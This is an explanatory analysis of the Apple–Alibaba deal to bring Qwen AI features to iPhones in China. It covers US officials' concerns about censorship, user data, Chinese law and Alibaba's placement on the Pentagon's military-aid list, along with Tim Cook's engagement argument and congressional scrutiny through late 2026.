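American officials were asking Apple about the deal more than a year before anyone could test the Chinese version. The New York Times (2025) reported on 17 May 2025 that the White House and the House Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had raised the deal directly with Apple executives. The article, reprinted in ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025), relied on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

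Officials at meetings in Washington asked about the terms of the deal, the data Apple would share with Alibaba, and any legal commitments Apple would make to Chinese regulators. Apple's executives met the House committee in March, the month Cook praised DeepSeek in Beijing. Two of the sources said the executives could not answer most of the questions.

Reuters wrote in *Trump administration concerned by Apple's plan to put Alibaba's AI on iPhones* that it could not immediately confirm this account. But Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, made a similar complaint on the record, telling the Times it was "extremely disturbing that Apple has not been transparent about its agreement". He called Alibaba a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. He also said the partnership could help Alibaba collect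 data to refine its models while Apple ignored the fundamental rights of its Chinese customers.

Greg Allen, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was more concerned about competition. "We just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster," he said. He thought Apple had a motive to help Alibaba improve its AI, because better AI would make iPhones easier to sell in China.

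Apple's executives may have had little to tell the committee in March 2025, because Chinese regulators had not approved anything and could still demand changes. The companies have since announced terms for users' data, but no commitments to regulators.

### Censorship

Officials worried that the deal would give censored Chinese chatbots a wider audience. There is good evidence that such models are censored. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI, tested DeepSeek's R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and R1 refused about 85% of them. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested.

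The second result is arguably more worrying, since slanted answers are harder to notice. However, neither figure describes ordinary use, because Promptfoo chose its prompts for their sensitivity. Someone who wants a politer email to a manager would rarely run into the same restrictions.

Both tests also covered DeepSeek's R1 rather than Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba has to follow the same content rules, so Qwen on an iPhone will probably avoid many of the same subjects, but it could refuse more or less often than R1 did.

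Apple's defenders can reply that Chinese customers already use censored chatbots. Richard Kramer of Arete Research, an investment advisory firm, told the Times that iPhone owners in China could download AI apps if the Alibaba deal collapsed. Those apps must follow the same censorship rules, so blocking the deal would not have given anyone an uncensored assistant.

This reply works well for Qwen, which users can leave switched off, but less well for the filter that Apple and Alibaba reportedly built for the phone's own models. A chatbot app restricts only the people who open it, but a compulsory filter could affect anyone who uses Apple's tools to rewrite a private message. Apple would also be helping to build that restriction.

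### Users' data

Officials feared that Alibaba would use requests from millions of phones to improve its AI models, and that the Chinese military would then benefit. Such requests show what people want from an assistant, and follow-up questions show where its answers failed. Developers can turn these exchanges into training examples.

If Alibaba keeps its promise not to train on requests or answers, the partnership won't improve its models in this way. But outsiders would struggle to check whether it keeps the promise, because it trains its models on its own computers.

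The data may also matter less than the critics assumed. DeepSeek, for example, did most of R1's reasoning training without using conversations with users. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China attributes much of China's apparent progress in AI to capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. It also finds that American companies help supply data for training Chinese models, so the committees would probably not dismiss the concern about Apple. But emails that iPhone users want reworded are a less obvious source of military capability than the output of the best American models.

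Alibaba can benefit from the deal even if it doesn't train on any requests. Its shares fell by as much as 4.8% on the first trading day after the Times article, according to *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025). The company had just reported disappointing revenue, which probably contributed to the fall. But Catherine Lim, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that US resistance threatened Alibaba's potential cloud revenue, and that the company might delay spending on research and infrastructure until the situation was clearer.

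The deal also helps Alibaba's reputation. When the companies announced the integration in October 2026, Wang Xiaojie of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications told Xinhua that no leading global hardware maker had previously used a Chinese model as its main system-level AI in China. The claim probably overstates Qwen's role on the phone, but it may still impress other customers. Allen's objection is stronger when it is based on the benefits to Alibaba's finances and reputation than when it is based on the data.

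### Exposure to Chinese law

Congressional officials were alarmed that Apple had asked Chinese regulators to approve the partnership. They feared Apple might make concessions or sign an agreement that subjected it to Chinese law. Apple's business in China was already subject to Chinese law, so the more serious worry is that each new service that needs approval gives Beijing another approval it can withhold.

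Apple has faced such pressure over iCloud, its online storage service. In February 2018, to comply with new Chinese rules on cloud services, it transferred the operation of mainland Chinese iCloud accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. This allowed Chinese authorities to seek the contents of an account through their own legal system, when previously they had needed to go through the American one.

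Apple said it had argued against the requirement and lost. It also said that it controlled the encryption keys, not its Chinese partner, and that it had created no back doors. Critics can fairly point out that Apple complied when it could have withdrawn the service. If Beijing later demands more access to AI requests, Apple's compliance over iCloud is a reason to expect it to give way.

The technical risks differ, however. iCloud keeps photos, documents and backups for years, so the authorities have a large store of material to demand. Requests that stay on the phone add nothing to that store. A request to Qwen goes to a Chinese company that must obey Chinese law whatever Apple wants, and Apple holds no key that could protect it. Chinese users who choose Qwen are therefore the most exposed. The announced terms give Alibaba no access to the data of iPhone users in other countries.

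### Alibaba and the Chinese military

Krishnamoorthi's accusation about the military now has official support. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg wrote to Congress on 7 October 2025 that Alibaba belonged on the Pentagon's list of companies that aid the Chinese military. A version of the list naming Alibaba appeared briefly in February 2026, and the Pentagon formally added the company on 8 June.

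The list, which Congress ordered in 2021, now has 188 entries. It covers companies that the Chinese military controls or that contribute to China's defense industry. According to Tang (2026), in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD as aiding*, the Pentagon said Alibaba helps that industry because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Pentagon also alleges that Alibaba is affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned assets.

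Alibaba denies any military ties and sued in June to get off the list. It argues it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with the state-assets commission. It also says every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the ministry, and wrote in its petition that "a regulator is not an affiliate" (quoted in Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

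That is a good answer to the Pentagon's public reason. The same ministry issued the network permits for Apple's AI features, and nobody concludes that this makes Apple a Chinese military company. The Pentagon presumably means a closer tie than ordinary regulation, but it did not specify one in its public reason.

A more serious allegation emerged in November 2025, when the Financial Times reported on a White House memo claiming that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it nonsense. If it is true, the case against Alibaba is much stronger than the Pentagon's public explanation suggests, but outsiders cannot judge the intelligence behind it.

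Some courts have been skeptical of the Pentagon's evidence against other companies. In August 2026 an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified evidence did not support one of the Pentagon's conclusions, and it told a lower court to reconsider the case. The biotech company WuXi AppTec won an order blocking its own listing that month.

On 26 October a federal judge blocked a rule that kept the Pentagon from dealing with companies whose lobbyists also worked for Alibaba. The ruling did not remove Alibaba from the China blacklist (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026). The court will decide separately whether to remove it, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026).

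Being on the list does not prevent Alibaba from working with Apple. Listing carries no formal sanctions, but it restricts Pentagon contracts with a company and, from 2027, Pentagon purchases of its products through third parties. Baidu, which provides the default image search in Apple's Chinese version, is also on the list. In 2025 the Trump administration had discussed a much tougher list that would have prohibited Alibaba and other Chinese AI companies from doing business with American ones, which could have ended the partnership.

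### What blocking the deal would achieve

The partnership is aimed at customers in China. According to Xinhua, the Qwen features are for people who buy a compatible iPhone in China, or whose device location and Apple account are both set to China. Taken literally, this might let someone who buys an iPhone in Shanghai keep access to Qwen after moving abroad, but an American who buys a phone at home and uses it there will not get it.

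Chinese customers can also buy similar features from Apple's competitors. Huawei and OPPO had AI services approved in July in the same group as Apple's. If Washington had blocked the deal, some customers would probably have bought phones from those companies instead, whose AI also has to follow Chinese rules.

Analysts disagreed about how much this would hurt Apple. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Yang that Apple had "much more to lose than Alibaba" and that its phones would become less competitive without a Chinese AI partner. Kramer thought iPhones would be harder to sell but expected people to keep buying them. He added that Alibaba, a large online retailer, could help with sales. Apple's Chinese revenue grew strongly before the AI features arrived, which suggests that Kramer's milder view was closer to the truth.

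The existence of rival phones also weakens Allen's argument somewhat. Many people who ask Qwen a question through Siri would otherwise have asked another Chinese chatbot. Part of Alibaba's gain therefore comes from its Chinese competitors, and China's AI industry as a whole gains less than Alibaba does. But Allen objected to American companies helping at all, and Apple's engineers still have to make Alibaba's product work well on the iPhone.

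### Cook's case for engagement

Cook had defended working under Chinese rules long before the Alibaba deal. In 2017 Apple removed dozens of apps from its Chinese store at the government's request, including virtual private networks, which let people get around China's internet blocks. BusinessLIVE (2017) reported criticism from local users and rights groups, and a Democratic senator said Apple had a moral obligation to promote free expression. That December Cook spoke at the World Internet Conference, a Chinese state event, and critics accused him of endorsing China's censored version of the internet.

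Cook responded to the criticism in Guangzhou on 6 December 2017. According to Marinova (2017), in *‘I Believe Strongly in Freedoms.’ Tim Cook Responds to Criticism*, he said that he believed strongly in freedoms, but that every country decides its own laws and a company that enters a market is subject to them. He said a company could take part or complain from outside, and that he preferred to take part because "nothing ever changes from the sideline" (AppleInsider, *Apple CEO Tim Cook talks Chinese supply chain, censorship and more*). He hoped that some of the removed apps would eventually return.

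Cook made two separate arguments. The first is that a company has to obey the law where it operates, which explains why Apple complies once it has decided to stay in China but not why it should stay. The second is that staying gives Apple a chance to improve things, but the record of its Chinese app store since then does not support this prediction well. In April 2024, for example, Apple removed WhatsApp and Threads from the store after an order from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

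Engagement may have had smaller, less visible benefits. For example, Apple might have negotiated better privacy terms for its AI features than regulators first wanted, such as keeping simple requests on the phone. But Cook argued for engagement as a way to change China's rules, and in the Alibaba deal Apple changed its product instead.

### Pressure from Congress in 2026

In 2022 the US government pressured Apple into dropping a plan to buy memory chips from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese supplier, without passing a law. Apple could buy memory elsewhere, but it had no comparable alternative to a Chinese partner for AI in China, which helps explain why similar pressure did not end the Alibaba deal.

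The chip dispute returned in July 2026, when a global shortage had raised memory prices and Apple was reportedly considering chips from YMTC and another Chinese supplier, CXMT. A bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks and Chuck Schumer wrote to Cook, then still chief executive, urging him not to use either company's chips. They asked Apple to commit to this by 21 August. According to IANS's *US lawmakers ask Apple to drop plans to source chips* (2026), the senators objected even to chips for devices sold only in China, because Apple could later use them worldwide.

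The senators were therefore rejecting the same argument that supporters of the Alibaba deal make, that the technology would be used only in China. Their reasoning applies better to chips than to AI models, since a memory chip that works in a Chinese iPhone could also work in an American one. Apple has much less reason to bring Qwen to the United States, where the company already works with OpenAI and Google.

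On 20 November 2026, three weeks after Apple and Alibaba announced the integration, the two House committees published the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) on Chinese open-weight models in American companies. They compared the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. In an investigation that began in April, the committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They did not examine Apple.

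One of the cases involves Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that Airbnb runs customized versions of them on infrastructure in the United States, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. It also says that Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Airbnb's case therefore raises the committees' concern about American dependence on Chinese AI more directly than Apple's does, but Apple's partnership does more for Alibaba because it brings the company users and publicity.

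By early December 2026, no US law or order had blocked the Apple deal, and Alibaba was still in court challenging its place on the Pentagon's list. Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) reported that Apple's AI trial in China had begun on 4 November as planned.
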